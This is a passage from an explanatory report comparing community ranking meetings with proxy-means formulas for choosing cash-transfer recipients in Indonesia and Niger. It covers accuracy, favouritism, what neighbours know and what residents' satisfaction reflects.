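In the villages where residents had full control, Sumarto and colleagues found that both households and village heads were more satisfied with the process. Unlike in the first trial, however, people did not want to make fewer changes to the list. In the 2014 report, which also included villages where residents could only add names, people were about six percentage points less likely to think the list had missed a deserving household. That may only be because the lists were longer and so left fewer people out. The evidence that residents liked the selection process is therefore stronger than the evidence that they agreed with the names on the list.

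### Eight million households

The national programme began in April 2020, when the pandemic was pushing people into poverty faster than the government could update its records. The last full survey for the official formula dated from 2015. J-PAL's case study *Community-based targeting to combat Covid-19-induced poverty* reports that the ministry responsible for villages had planned to use the existing database. A government anti-poverty team then sent the ministry a memo that drew heavily on the first trial, and the government decided to involve the villages. J-PAL is a research network, and three of that trial's authors belong to it.

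Each village could spend up to about 30 percent of its annual grant from the national government on cash for needy households that received no other assistance. The process used no outside facilitators or cards on a string. The village head appointed a committee of at least three people, who visited the neighbourhoods and asked their heads which households were poor. The committee noted whether each household had lost its income, had been left off earlier lists, had a chronically ill member or was otherwise vulnerable. A public meeting with the elected village council then reviewed and approved the list. By November 2020, over 8 million households had received an average of about $150.

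Since every village used this method, there was no formula group to compare it with. Sumarto and colleagues instead used a national survey that recorded households' consumption and possessions in March 2020, just before the programme began, and revisited some of the same households in September. They used the March data to simulate which households a formula would have selected, with the same number of places in each village, and compared them with the households the villages had chosen. They then did the same for the two experiments.

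| | First trial | Family Hope Programme | National programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per household | $3, once | Almost $1,000 over six years | About $150 over some months |
| Households selected | About 3,900 | Over 6,300 | Over 8 million |
| Fall in the odds of selection when consumption doubles | 59% | 68% | 38% |
| Extra consumption of the communities' recipients, compared with the simulated formula's | 6% | 10% | 13% |
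| Satisfaction compared with the formula | Higher | Higher | Not measured |

The odds are the chance of getting the money divided by the chance of not getting it. In the first trial, if a household with an even chance doubled its consumption, its chance would fall to about 29 percent. Villages favoured poorer households in all three settings. They appear to have done so less strongly in the national programme, but its rules excluded families who already received other benefits, including many of the very poorest. When Sumarto and colleagues counted everyone in rural areas who received any government assistance, doubling a household's consumption reduced its odds by 56 percent, close to the figure in the first trial.

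As in Bangladesh, the comparison of recipients' consumption is biased towards the formula, because the simulation took its data on possessions from the same survey as the consumption figures. In the first trial, the gap was about 6 percent against the simulated formula but about 3 percent against the one officials used. The 10 percent figure for the Family Hope Programme rests on about 150 surveyed recipients and could be due to chance. The 13 percent figure is much more precise, but Sumarto and colleagues regard the simulated formula as an upper bound on what a real one could have achieved.

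Whether 13 percent is a small loss depends partly on the welfare weights. With the σ of 3 that Aiken and colleagues used in Bangladesh, a dollar counts about 31 percent less for someone who consumes 13 percent more. A planner with those weights would have wanted a better list in April 2020, but none was available. The 2015 data could not show who had just lost work, and a new survey would have delayed the money.

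The programme continued on a smaller scale after the emergency. Village meetings still decide who receives the village-fund transfer, according to Fajar's Indonesian news article *Siapa Saja yang Dapat BLT Dana Desa 2026?* (2026). But the surveys that followed the national programme did not record whether people were satisfied with the lists. The evidence that Indonesian villagers prefer to choose the recipients themselves comes from the two experiments, in which trained facilitators ran the meetings.

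## Why the lists differ: knowledge, fatigue, favouritism or another idea of poverty

When villagers choose a household that the formula would leave out, they may be favouring a friend, getting tired, or mistaken about how the household lives. They may also mean something by "poor" that a consumption survey does not measure. Alatas and colleagues built tests of all four explanations into the first Indonesian trial.

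### Leaders and their relatives

Leaders who want to steer money to their families should find it easier when few other people are in the room. For the leaders-only meetings, the subvillage head could invite at most seven people, usually religious leaders, teachers and others who regularly took part in village decisions. In a later survey, 18 percent of households in these villages said they had attended a meeting, compared with 48 percent where the facilitator invited everyone. Yet error rates differed by less than half a percentage point between the two kinds of meeting, which could easily be due to chance.

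The error rates would also match if leaders dominated the open meetings. The facilitators thought this unlikely, reporting that a few people dominated the conversation in only 15 percent of meetings. The researchers also looked at surveyed households that included a leader or a leader's relative. Compared with other households, these were about seven percentage points less likely to get the money when residents chose than when the formula did. This disadvantage seemed to shrink to less than three points in the leaders-only meetings, which may be a sign that leaders treated their own families more generously, but the change was not statistically significant.

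Three dollars may be too little to tempt a village head. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Does Elite Capture Matter?*, therefore repeated the test in 400 villages of the Family Hope Programme experiment, where the benefit was far larger. Among households with the same consumption, the families of formal leaders, such as village heads, were about four percentage points less likely than others to receive the benefit when residents chose, and about three points less likely under the formula. Limiting the meeting to leaders again made no significant difference.

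The same survey did find favouritism in three older national programmes, which provided cash, health insurance and subsidized rice. At the same level of consumption, formal leaders' families were between three and eight percentage points more likely than others to benefit, while the families of informal leaders, such as teachers and clerics, were six or seven points less likely. Alatas and colleagues suggest that a leader's family can plausibly claim to be in the middle of the income distribution but not in the bottom tenth, and the older programmes served between 39 and 75 percent of households. In the experiments, the public ranking or the small number of places may have stopped leaders in the same villages from favouring their families.

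### The order of the cards

Ranking a whole neighbourhood is tedious. With 54 households, even the most efficient procedure needs about six comparisons to place the last card. The facilitator had shuffled the cards, so when a household came up did not depend on how poor it was. If residents made more mistakes with later cards, the procedure would be the cause.

Alatas and colleagues found that the error rate was lowest for the first few households, rose sharply within the first fifth of the cards, and was five to ten percentage points higher in the second half of the meeting. When they fitted a straight line to the errors in the community villages, the last household was 5.6 percentage points more likely than the first to be misclassified. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. Most of the extra errors came from better-off households that got onto the list because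 their cards came late.

On that straight line, the first household's error rate is 2.8 points below the average for the meeting. The villagers' average was about three points worse than the formula's, so they would have roughly matched the formula if they had ranked every household as accurately as the first. Fatigue could, in principle, explain the whole gap in accuracy.

The hybrid villages give a reason to doubt that fatigue made the residents' lists less accurate than the formula's. Residents there ranked everyone in the same way, but government enumerators then visited the households ranked poorest, one and a half times as many as there were places, and used the formula to choose among them. The order of the cards had almost no effect on the final errors, yet the hybrid lists were 2.9 points less accurate than the formula's. If fatigue had caused the gap, it should have been smaller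 in these villages.

The timing of the errors is also hard to explain by fatigue. After a fifth of the cards, residents had placed only about 11 households and can hardly have been exhausted. Around that point, the facilitator began using the middle of the string as a shortcut, which may have caused some of the mistakes.

### What neighbours know

Before the villages heard about the programme, interviewers asked the surveyed households to rank one another privately from poorest to richest. Alatas and colleagues used these rankings to test whether neighbours knew anything about consumption that the formula missed. They compared households with the same formula score and checked whether neighbours ranked those with higher consumption as richer.

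The neighbours did have some knowledge of consumption that the formula missed, but its effect on their rankings was small. If a household moved up 50 percentiles in consumption while its formula score stayed the same, its neighbours ranked it about seven percentiles higher. The same move in the formula score, with consumption unchanged, raised its rank by about 18 percentiles. When the researchers controlled for every trait in the formula separately, the seven-percentile effect fell to about four. Both effects are statistically significant. In Bangladesh, by contrast, residents' rankings added almost no information beyond the formula's traits.

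The villagers also seemed to know most of what the formula used. They ranked a household with a car about 12 percentiles higher than a similar one without, and a household with a motorbike about eight percentiles higher. The researchers did not ask people directly what their neighbours owned, because respondents might have felt they were informing on them. They concluded that the villagers had most of the formula's information but combined it differently, and that missing information was not the main reason for the gap.

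*Network Structure and the Aggregation of Information* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012), a second study of the same villages, reports less favourable results. The researchers split each person's private ranking into pairs of households. People got 50 percent of the pairs wrong when judged by consumption, and 46 percent wrong when judged by how households rated themselves. Random guessing would also get 50 percent wrong. However, the researchers counted a pair as wrong if the respondent could not rank it, so people who did answer were right more than half the time.

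Knowledge also varied from person to person. People with more family and social ties made fewer mistakes, and they were better at ranking households close to them in the network. If knowledge is scattered like this, a meeting that pools it might rank households better than its average member would.

### Villagers paid to be accurate

People who own more usually consume more, so a neighbour can rank consumption fairly well just by looking at houses and fields. A correlation between rankings and consumption therefore cannot show whether neighbours know who has had a bad harvest or lost a job, though that knowledge is supposed to be the advantage of asking them.

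*How much do our neighbors really know?* (Trachtman, Permana and Sahadewo, 2025) tested this directly with families in Central Java, one of the provinces in the first trial. *Are our neighbors really that nosy?*, a blog post Trachtman wrote before the paper was published, describes the design. The researchers visited 300 families in ten rice-growing neighbourhoods of 50 to 70 households each, where neighbours should be especially likely to know each other's circumstances. Almost everyone belonged to a community organization, and when shown the names of 20 randomly chosen local families, participants said they knew an average of 13 very well.

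Each participant ranked the same ten families four times. In one task, they ranked the families from poorest to richest, using whatever criteria they liked, and some of the families they ranked poorest received a small payment. In the other three, they ranked the families by food spending per person, need for additional money and value of assets. Here participants earned more the closer their rankings came to the families' own survey answers, which gave them a reason to report what they knew instead of favouring families they wanted to help.

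Participants' rankings matched the survey poorly on all three measures, and significantly worse for food spending and need than for assets. The researchers also asked each participant whether three other randomly chosen families had recently suffered a setback, such as a poor harvest or a death. Participants said they did not know in 43 percent of cases, and their answers in the rest were no more accurate than guesses. FKP (2022), an Indonesian seminar series where Trachtman presented the work, reports that participants correctly identified families who had suffered a setback only 13 percent of the time. Rankings made in group meetings were generally no closer to the survey than those made by individuals.

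When participants ranked families from poorest to richest, they relied mainly on wealth. Their poverty rankings correlated at 0.89 with their own asset rankings, and they usually justified their choices by citing how much land a family owned.

These results seriously weaken the claim that villagers notice temporary hardship that a formula would miss. They do less to weaken the first trial's finding that neighbours know something beyond the formula, because that knowledge could be about lasting wealth. For example, Alatas and colleagues did not control for farmland, and villagers can see who farms which field.

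But the results also make it harder to dismiss ignorance as a cause of the gap. The participants could not rank food spending well even when the researchers paid them to. If villagers elsewhere know as little, their lists would differ from a consumption ranking even if they agreed with the government that consumption was what mattered. Trachtman cautions that the findings may depend on the setting, and ten similar neighbourhoods are not enough evidence about the whole country.

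### A different yardstick

If the lists differed only because villagers lacked knowledge or were tired, the villagers' lists should match every measure of poverty less well. Alatas and colleagues compared the lists with four measures from the survey they carried out before the programme: consumption, the neighbours' private rankings, a private ranking by the subvillage head, and each household's rating of itself on a six-step ladder from poorest to richest.

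| Measure of poverty | Rank correlation with the formula's list | Change under community targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.451 | −0.065 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.506 | +0.246 |
| Subvillage head's private ranking | 0.456 | +0.248 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.343 | +0.102 |

All four changes are statistically significant. The villagers' lists were further from consumption but closer to the other measures, which suggests that the villagers were using a different idea of poverty. That idea also seems to have been widely shared. Holding the meeting during the day raised the share of households represented by women by about ten percentage points, to 49 percent, but did not significantly change how well the list matched any of the four measures. Limiting the meeting to leaders did not significantly change the match either.

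The result for neighbours' rankings is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Much the same people answered much the same question in the meeting and the private survey, so their answers would agree even if they all shared a false belief about a family. The same objection applies to the later experiment on the Family Hope Programme. Sumarto and colleagues found that neighbours had ranked the recipients chosen by communities about six percentiles poorer than those selected by the formula, and took this as evidence against the explanation that communities were poorly informed. The finding is good evidence that villagers acted on their beliefs, but not that those beliefs were accurate.

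The self-ratings are more convincing, because a family knows its own circumstances. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the neighbours' rankings but only 0.26 with consumption. The neighbours' opinions therefore come closer than the consumption survey to what people mean when they call themselves poor.

Trachtman, in *Harnessing local knowledge to target transfers at the poorest households*, suggests that villagers may be picking up on how much an extra dollar would be worth to each household. Economists can estimate this from what families buy, which may differ widely even when their total spending is the same. In the data from the first trial, this estimate partly explained why villagers ranked some households as poor despite their consumption. The villagers' lists also did about as well as the formula's on this measure, or better. Sumarto and colleagues found a similar pattern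 with food, which tends to take up more of a poor family's budget. At the same total consumption, each additional ten percentage points of the budget spent on food raised a household's odds of selection by about 24 percent in the first trial and about 8 percent in the national programme.

### What villagers weighed at equal consumption

To find out what moved a household up or down the villagers' ranking, Alatas and colleagues ran a regression on its position, from 0 for the poorest surveyed household in the subvillage to 1 for the richest. For the meetings, the main part of the result was:

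position = 0.197 × log(consumption per person) + 0.154 × log(household size) − 0.108 (if widowed) + 0.051 (if related to leaders) + …

In the imaginary village of six households, the equation supports choosing D, the widow, over C, the couple. C's lower consumption counts for only three percentage points in C's favour, while D's widowhood counts for 11 in D's. If D lives alone, household size adds almost 11 more, which places D about 18 points poorer than C overall.

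*Household size* matters because larger households can share costs. Under the equation, a household twice as large needs only about 16 percent more total consumption to keep the same position, whereas the OECD scale adds 50 percent for a second adult. The equation probably exaggerates the villagers' view, because random error in the consumption survey makes consumption look less important than it is, and household size more important by comparison. The pattern was also weaker in the national programme, where each extra member reduced a household's odds of selection by about 4 percent, compared with 17 percent in the first trial.

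Villagers ranked households with well-connected relatives as better off, by five points in the meetings and nine in the neighbours' private rankings. Alatas and colleagues suggest that such a family can expect help in a crisis, so it is more secure than its present consumption implies. This could also explain why leaders' relatives were less likely to get the money. Similarly, villagers considered households richer if they kept more of their savings in a bank.

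Widowhood is the trait that villagers weight most consistently. Sumarto and colleagues estimate that, with consumption and other traits held constant, it multiplied a household's odds of selection by about 2.2 in the first trial, 1.7 in the Family Hope Programme and 1.3 in the national programme. Yet widowed households rated themselves only about one percentage point poorer than others with the same consumption, a difference that could be due to chance. Neighbours may be thinking of risks that widows do not count as present poverty. They may also feel that a widow ought to get help even if she lives no worse than they do. The self-ratings support the villagers' idea of poverty in general, but give little support to its best-known example, widowhood.

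*Schooling* is harder to interpret. In the private rankings, neighbours placed a household about three points poorer if its head had no more than a primary education. The difference in the meetings was only about one point and could be due to chance. Alatas and colleagues offer two explanations. Villagers may be judging people's ability to earn, and may think an educated person who earns little is at fault and should not get a subsidy. Or they may not know what the family consumes and so use schooling as a visible sign of poverty. The researchers add that the second explanation would require villagers to give schooling more weight than it deserves as a sign of consumption.

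That condition may be too strict, because the regression compares households with the same *recorded* consumption. Suppose a teacher and a labourer report the same spending in a month when the teacher has spent unusually little. A neighbour who ranks the teacher as richer may be right about the two households' usual consumption and may be giving schooling the right weight. This could also explain some of the villagers' other apparent departures from consumption.

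Villagers ranked households that spent more on tobacco and alcohol as slightly poorer than others with the same total consumption, so they were not using the ranking to punish bad habits. They seemed to see this spending as a burden on the whole family. At the meetings, villagers also ranked ethnic minorities about five points poorer than others with the same consumption, which made minorities more likely to get the money.

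### Matching the remedy to the cause

Alatas and colleagues had hoped that the government's check in the Indonesian hybrid would stop leaders from favouring their families, but the villages turned out not to have this problem. The hybrid cost $166 per village, more than twice as much as community targeting alone, and made the lists hardly any more accurate. It also reduced complaints in the box by only about half as much as community targeting did, and households were not significantly more satisfied than under the formula.

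*Safeguards against favouritism* make more sense in the older national programmes, where formal leaders' families did gain, but even there the benefit would be small. Alatas and colleagues estimated how much of the welfare gain from a perfect list each programme achieved. Ending favouritism by formal leaders would raise that share by about half a percentage point, on average across those programmes and the Family Hope Programme. Applying the formula to every household, using data from a good survey firm, would raise it by between 7 and 17 points. For the Family Hope Programme, the researchers could separate the effect of covering every household from that of using better data, and most of the improvement came from recording households' traits more accurately.

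Better data would help where the formula or the villagers are mistaken about how a household lives. If neighbours do not know whose harvest has failed, they will not find out by discussing it longer, and a programme for families with failed harvests needs another source, such as the families themselves.

*Better elicitation* can help when people know more than the procedure draws out. Before half of the meetings in the first trial, the facilitator asked residents to name the ten poorest households. This raised the list's correlation with households' self-ratings by about 0.06, though the effect was significant only at the 10 percent level. Asking about particular problems may also help. In the national programme, whose committees had to note chronic illness, Sumarto and colleagues found that illness raised a household's odds of selection by about 13 percent among households with equal consumption.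 They found no clear effect in the first trial, where the facilitator asked only who was better off.

None of these measures would resolve *a disagreement about the objective*. A formula that predicted consumption more accurately would exclude the widow more reliably. The government would have to decide whether the target should include household size, insecurity and widowhood as well as consumption. The facilitator asked villagers to rank their neighbours but not to give their reasons, so the meetings cannot show whether villagers put widows first because they seem worse off or because they seem more deserving.

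## What satisfaction measures: the list, the procedure or one's own gain

An Indonesian villager who told an interviewer that she was satisfied with the selection may have meant that the right families were on the list. Or she may have been satisfied because she liked being asked, thought villagers rather than officials should decide such things, or got the money herself.

The right response from a government would depend on the reason. If villagers care only about who is on the list, a computer that learned to reproduce their choices could satisfy them without a meeting. If they care about deciding for themselves, the same list from a computer would satisfy them less. And if satisfaction mostly reflects who got paid, a programme could raise it by paying more people, whatever they thought of the list or the procedure.

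### What the first trial can rule out

People's own gains cannot explain much of the difference in satisfaction in the first Indonesian trial, because about 30 percent of households got the money under each method. The Family Hope Programme experiment is weaker evidence against this explanation because its community lists were longer.

People's own gain could still affect satisfaction indirectly. A formula may leave out a family that feels entitled to help and pay one that expected nothing, while a meeting might do the reverse. Both lists would include the same number of families, but fewer of those left out by the meeting would be angry.

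Alatas and colleagues discuss the other two explanations in a footnote. Residents were equally satisfied whether the facilitator had invited everyone or only the leaders, although far more households attended the open meetings. Taking part in person therefore does not seem to explain their satisfaction. They may have liked the list itself or knowing that someone local had drawn it up.

To separate these possibilities, Alatas and colleagues calculated an approximate formula score for the surveyed households and compared it with each village's list. The villagers' greater satisfaction did not depend on how closely their list matched the formula. The researchers took this as a sign that knowing about the local process mattered most. They added that residents wanted fewer changes to the community lists, so the names may have mattered too.

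The comparison with the formula is weak evidence that satisfaction depends on the procedure. If people care only about the names, they should be equally satisfied with a meeting whether or not a formula would have picked the same ones, because the meeting gives them the names they want either way. The researchers would have found the same pattern if people cared only about the procedure. A better test would compare satisfaction with lists that differ in how well they match the residents' own view of who is poor. The lists should differ most in this respect in the villages where a formula made the choice, but those villages held no meeting to show whom the residents would have chosen.

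### A score learned from villagers' rankings

Wiegand (2020), in *Welfare Measurement and Poverty Targeting Based on Participatory Wealth Rankings*, worked around this problem using data from the same trial. He built a formula that predicts where villagers would rank a household and applied it to villages that had never ranked anyone.

The formula gives each household a score *s*, which is a weighted sum of traits such as its size, schooling, housing and possessions. Wiegand assumed that villagers rank households by this score plus a random term for everything the traits leave out. Number the households in a village from 1 for the poorest to *n* for the richest. If the random term follows a particular bell-like curve (the type I extreme value distribution), the probability of the whole ranking is a product of simple fractions, one for each *k* from 2 to *n*:

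exp(*s*ₖ) / [exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₖ)]

The fraction for *k* = *n* is the probability that villagers consider household *n* the richest. The fraction for *k* = *n* − 1 is the probability that they consider household *n* − 1 the richest of those that remain, and so on down to the last pair. If two households' scores differ by 1, villagers have a 73 percent chance of ranking the higher-scoring one as better off. A computer searches for the weights that make the villages' actual rankings most probable. Statisticians call this model a rank-ordered logit, and economists first used it to study consumer preferences.

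Wiegand fitted the weights to the hybrid villages, where residents had ranked everyone and officials had then recorded the traits of the households ranked poorest. He used separate weights for the urban and rural parts of each province. Before scoring each hybrid village, he refitted the weights without it so that its ranking could not influence its score.

He then defined a list's accuracy as the share of households it treats correctly by this score. If a village has 16 places, the 16 households with the lowest scores should get the money and the rest should not. In the imaginary village of six households, suppose A, B and D have the lowest scores and are also the households the villagers consider poorest. The formula's list of A, B and C treats four of the six households correctly, so its accuracy is 67 percent, compared with 100 percent when measured by consumption.

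### Satisfaction in villages that held no meeting

The most informative results come from the villages where officials used only the government's formula. None of these villages held a ranking meeting, so meetings cannot explain differences in satisfaction between them. Households were still more satisfied where the list happened to match the villagers' score more closely. An increase of ten percentage points in accuracy by that score went with an increase of about 0.13 in satisfaction on the scale from 1 to 4, a fall of about 12 percentage points in the share of people who named a household that did not belong on the list, and roughly a third fewer complaints to the subvillage head.

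In a subvillage of 54 households, replacing one wrongly chosen household with the right one would correct the treatment of two households, raising accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and satisfaction by about 0.05. Five such swaps would raise satisfaction by about 0.24, nearly the whole difference between the community and formula villages in the trial.

Wiegand also measured each list's accuracy by predicted consumption and put both measures into the same regression. At a given level of accuracy by the villagers' score, greater accuracy by consumption did not make households more satisfied. The comparison may have been unfair, because he had fitted the two models to different data. The consumption model used nine households from each village in the trial, while the villagers' score used every household whose traits officials had recorded in the hybrid villages. When he refitted the villagers'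 score to the consumption model's survey data, the effect of accuracy by that score on overall satisfaction fell by about two-fifths and was no longer statistically significant. Its effects on whether people agreed with the list and thought the method appropriate remained significant.

No one assigned accurate lists to villages at random, so these comparisons are not themselves experimental. A formula probably matches local opinion best where the difference between rich and poor is obvious, and people in such places may argue less about any list. Wiegand adjusted for region, village size, local poverty and the share of households that got the money, but he could not adjust for how obvious that difference was.

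### How much is left for the meeting

Wiegand also claims that the ranking meeting itself added little. To test this, he compared community villages, where the residents' ranking was final, with hybrid villages, where officials made the last cut. This time he used the actual rankings to measure accuracy, which made every community list 100 percent accurate by definition. He also accounted for whether each household had received the money and whether it felt entitled to it.

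| Household's opinion | Community compared with hybrid | After adjusting for accuracy and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Agrees with the list | +10 points | +8 points |
| Says a poor household is missing | −21 points | −11 points |
| Says a household does not belong | −14 points | −1 point |
| Thinks the method appropriate, from 1 to 4 | +0.16 | +0.15 |

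All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. Most of the community villages' advantage in satisfaction disappears after the adjustment, as we would expect if people cared about the list. But accuracy hardly varies within the community group, so the data cannot clearly separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the method. The 95 percent confidence interval for the remaining difference in satisfaction runs from about −0.20 to 0.29, which includes the original 0.20. The estimated advantage barely changed when interviewers asked about the method instead of the outcome.

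Accuracy is also hard to interpret in the hybrid villages, because their lists were inaccurate exactly where officials had overridden the residents' ranking. People who had spent an evening ranking their neighbours may have resented being overruled, and that resentment would appear in the regression as dissatisfaction with the list. Wiegand recognizes the problem, which is one reason he also analysed the formula villages separately.

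Comparing hybrid with formula villages provides somewhat more evidence that the meeting helped. Households in the two groups were about equally satisfied, even before any adjustment. But those in hybrid villages were 11 points more likely to agree with the list, or 8 points after the adjustment, a difference significant only at the 10 percent level. Subvillage heads showed a much clearer preference for the hybrid method, rating villagers' satisfaction 0.53 higher in the hybrid villages, or 0.44 higher after the adjustment. Wiegand suggests that running the ranking may have made the heads feel important, or that they may have welcomed anything unlike the national programme, whose lists had caused so much trouble.

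Wiegand concludes that the rankings were popular "largely due to their outcome, not the procedure". His results from the formula villages are good evidence that people notice and care who is on the list, but his estimates for the meeting are too imprecise to show that this procedure did not matter.

An experiment could settle the dispute by varying the list and the procedure separately. Researchers could fit a score like Wiegand's to rankings from one set of villages, then randomly divide the remaining villages into three groups. The first group would hold meetings, the second would get lists from the score without a meeting, and the third would get lists from a consumption formula, also without a meeting. If the score reproduced the villagers' choices well, any difference in satisfaction between the first two groups would come from the procedure. A difference between the second and third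 groups would come from the list. The researchers would need to collect private rankings from every village to check how well the score worked, and to report recipients' and non-recipients' answers separately.

### Voting on village projects

An earlier Indonesian experiment came closer to changing the procedure without changing the decision. *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken 2010) studied 49 villages that were applying to a national programme for money to build things like roads, wells and irrigation channels. Each village proposed one project chosen by the whole village and one chosen only by women.

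Olken randomly assigned 17 villages to choose projects by ballot and left 32 with the usual meetings. Anyone could attend a meeting, but an average of only about 48 people came, in villages averaging 2,200 people. Most of those who came were officials or representatives of some group. In the ballot villages, all adults could vote at a polling place in or near their hamlet, using ballot papers with pictures of the projects. An average of 807 people voted, or 79 percent of those eligible. Small hamlet meetings drew up the options in the same way under both procedures.

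The ballot did not change what kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59 percent of choices in the ballot villages and 61 percent in the meeting villages. But averaged over both projects, people in the ballot villages thought much better of the process and its results. The share who said the project matched their wishes was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who expected to benefit from it was 18 points higher. Satisfaction with the programme as a whole was 13 points higher. The share who said they would contribute labour was 84 percent in the ballot villages and 70 percent in the meeting villages.

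The chosen projects still differed somewhat; for example, general projects in the ballot villages were more often in central hamlets. Olken therefore adjusted for the type of project, whether it was in the respondent's own hamlet, and whether it was the one the respondent had wanted most. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ballot's effect on overall satisfaction fell only from 0.10 to 0.09. Its effect on whether people expected to benefit personally fell from 0.13 to 0.09, so the choice of project explains some of that improvement.

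Only women could vote on the women's project. Women rated the fairness of the chosen project 0.07 higher in the ballot villages, while men rated it only 0.01 higher. For the general project, on which both could vote, the ratings of both men and women rose by about 0.1. This pattern is consistent with having a vote making people more satisfied with the result, though men may also have cared less about a project meant for women.

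Personal gain is an unlikely explanation here. The interviews took place before anyone knew which projects would get money, and only about a quarter of the proposals eventually did. Olken also found no systematic evidence that village leaders had compensated the losers.

The experiment shows that a procedure can raise satisfaction by itself, but the result may not carry over to lists of poor households. The ballot raised participation from about 2 percent of the population to most adults, a far bigger change than moving from leaders-only to open meetings in the cash trial. Voting on a road also does not require anyone to say publicly that one neighbour is poorer than another. A household that loses the vote may still use the road, but a household left off a list gets nothing.

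### Three methods in Niger

Niger is the clearest case where residents did not prefer the community method. Premand and Schnitzer worked with the government on a national programme that paid poor households about $20 a month for two years. They randomly assigned 318 villages to one of three ways of choosing recipients. On average, the money covered 43 percent of households, although 85 percent were below the national poverty line.

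One group of villages used a proxy means test. Another used a formula designed to find households at risk of hunger in the lean season, the months before the harvest. The formula predicted a food consumption score, which records how often a household has eaten various kinds of food in the past week.

In the community villages, an assembly chose three committees of five people each: one of leaders, one of women who were not leaders, and one of other residents who were not leaders. Each committee worked separately, placing a card for each household on a board coloured red, yellow and green according to how well the household could meet its needs over the whole year. Programme staff averaged each household's three ranks, discarding any that was far from the other two.

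The recipients that each method chose had the following characteristics before the payments began:

| Recipients' characteristics | Community | Food formula | Proxy means test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual consumption per person, in CFA francs | 118,000 | 114,000 | 103,000 |
| Below the national poverty line | 85% | 88% | 93% |
| Food-insecure | 14% | 11% | 15% |
| Months of food from own harvest | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
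| Among the poorest 43%, according to other residents | 62% | 52% | 59% |

Premand and Schnitzer report that the households chosen by community committees consumed 15 percent more than those chosen by the proxy means test. The committees' choices consumed only about 4 percent less than the households the committees left out, a difference that could be due to chance, but they owned less livestock and fewer possessions and had smaller food stocks.

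Recipients selected by the community did not differ significantly from those selected by the proxy means test in income, livestock, possessions or most measures of child malnutrition. The food formula did not identify more food-insecure households either, possibly because it predicted food insecurity for the lean season, while the researchers measured it during the harvest season.

### Winners, losers and the method

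Three to five months after payments began, interviewers returned to 162 of the villages and asked recipients and non-recipients what they thought of the selection. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, was 3.27 in the community villages and almost the same under both formulas. The averages hide a large difference between those who got the money and those who did not:

| | Recipients' satisfaction | Non-recipients' satisfaction | Recipients who would repeat the method | Non-recipients who would repeat the method |
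|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community | 3.64 | 2.93 | 95% | 65% |
| Food formula | 3.56 | 3.05 | 93% | 76% |
| Proxy means test | 3.63 | 2.96 | 93% | 72% |

(The rows for the formulas add the estimated difference to the community average.)

In the community villages, recipients were 0.70 points more satisfied than non-recipients, almost three times the difference between community targeting and the formula in the first Indonesian trial. Some of this gap may reflect other differences between the two groups, since recipients weren't chosen at random, but getting the money surely explains a good deal of it. If each group's satisfaction stayed the same, average satisfaction would be about 0.12 points higher in a village that served 60 percent of its households instead of 43, even with no improvement in the list or procedure.

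Non-recipients' opinions are more informative, because they have not been influenced by receiving money. They were 11 points more willing to repeat the food formula than the community method, and 7 points more willing to repeat the proxy means test, though the second difference is significant only at the 10 percent level. Their satisfaction did not differ significantly between methods. In the version of the study published in 2021, Premand and Schnitzer conclude that non-recipients considered the formulas more legitimate.

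In Niger, non-recipients in the proxy means test villages were 12 percentage points more likely than those in the community villages to say that their village's list included a household that was not poor. Yet they were, if anything, more willing to use the same method again. This is hard to explain if people care only about the list. The procedure itself seems to have counted against the community method.

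### Effects on food

Premand and Schnitzer also checked whether the choice of method affected what the money achieved. They compared how recipients' food supplies changed between the survey before the programme and the one a few months into it. The food consumption score rose by 4.7 points more among recipients chosen by the proxy means test than among those chosen by the community, about 11 percent of the community average, though this was significant only at the 10 percent level. Food stocks in the proxy means test group grew by three-quarters of a month's supply more than in the community group, and by 1.3 months' more than in the food formula group. They found no differences in reports of hunger or of conflict in the village.

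These comparisons are less reliable than the ones between villages, because each method chose different kinds of households. The proxy means test's recipients started with a slightly lower food consumption score, so they may have been partly recovering from a bad season and would have improved somewhat anyway. The researchers found no such differences among non-recipients, which suggests that general conditions did not change more in one group of villages than in another. Recipients under all three methods said they spent about two-thirds of the money on food, so different spending habits do not seem to explain the results.

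### Why Niger differed from Indonesia

Favouritism is a likely reason. Among households with the same measured welfare, the leaders' committees were 14 points more likely to select their own members' households than others, and the mixed committees were 20 points more likely. Averaging the three rankings reduced the advantage to 8 points, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. But residents may have judged the committees as much by what they suspected as by the final list. Almost half of those interviewed thought committee members might try to benefit themselves, and they were less willing to repeat the community method. In the Indonesian experiments, by contrast, leaders' families were less likely to get the money than other households with the same consumption.

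Missing knowledge may also have contributed. On average, 27 percent of the surveyed households in a village said they did not know a given household. Each committee was more likely to leave out a poor household if fewer people knew it. Averaging the rankings corrected this in the final list, but a family that few people know has good reason to prefer a formula to a committee.

*The lists themselves* gave residents less reason to prefer the community method in Niger than in Indonesia. In Indonesia, the villagers' lists matched their neighbours' private opinions much better than the formula's did. In Niger, other residents placed 62 percent of the community's recipients among the poorest, compared with 59 percent of the formula's, a difference that could be due to chance. If satisfaction depends on whether a list matches local opinion, as Wiegand argues, the community method had little advantage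 there. This would explain why people in Niger were about equally satisfied with the two methods, but not why non-recipients leaned towards the formula.

Premand and Schnitzer also mention differences in poverty, inequality and trust, and in how officials explained the methods. Where 85 percent of households are poor and the money covers only half of them, any method must leave out many families that everyone agrees are in need. Some people may find it easier to accept being left out by a formula than by 15 neighbours. The size of the payment is a less convincing explanation, since Indonesian villagers still preferred the community method when almost $1,000 was at stake.

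The two countries also differed in how much say residents had under each method. In Niger, most people in the community villages took no part in the ranking except to help choose the committees. The villages that used a formula held a public meeting to approve its list, as the community villages did. Residents there accepted more than 99 percent of the names, though field staff had the impression that people were reluctant to object in public.

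## Judgments of deservingness and when to discount them

Villagers who put a widow first may think that she is poor, or that she ought to be helped. Officials can check the first claim against evidence about her meals, debts and earnings. Before they act on the second, they need to know the villagers' reasons, because some reasons are much easier to defend than others.

### What makes someone seem deserving

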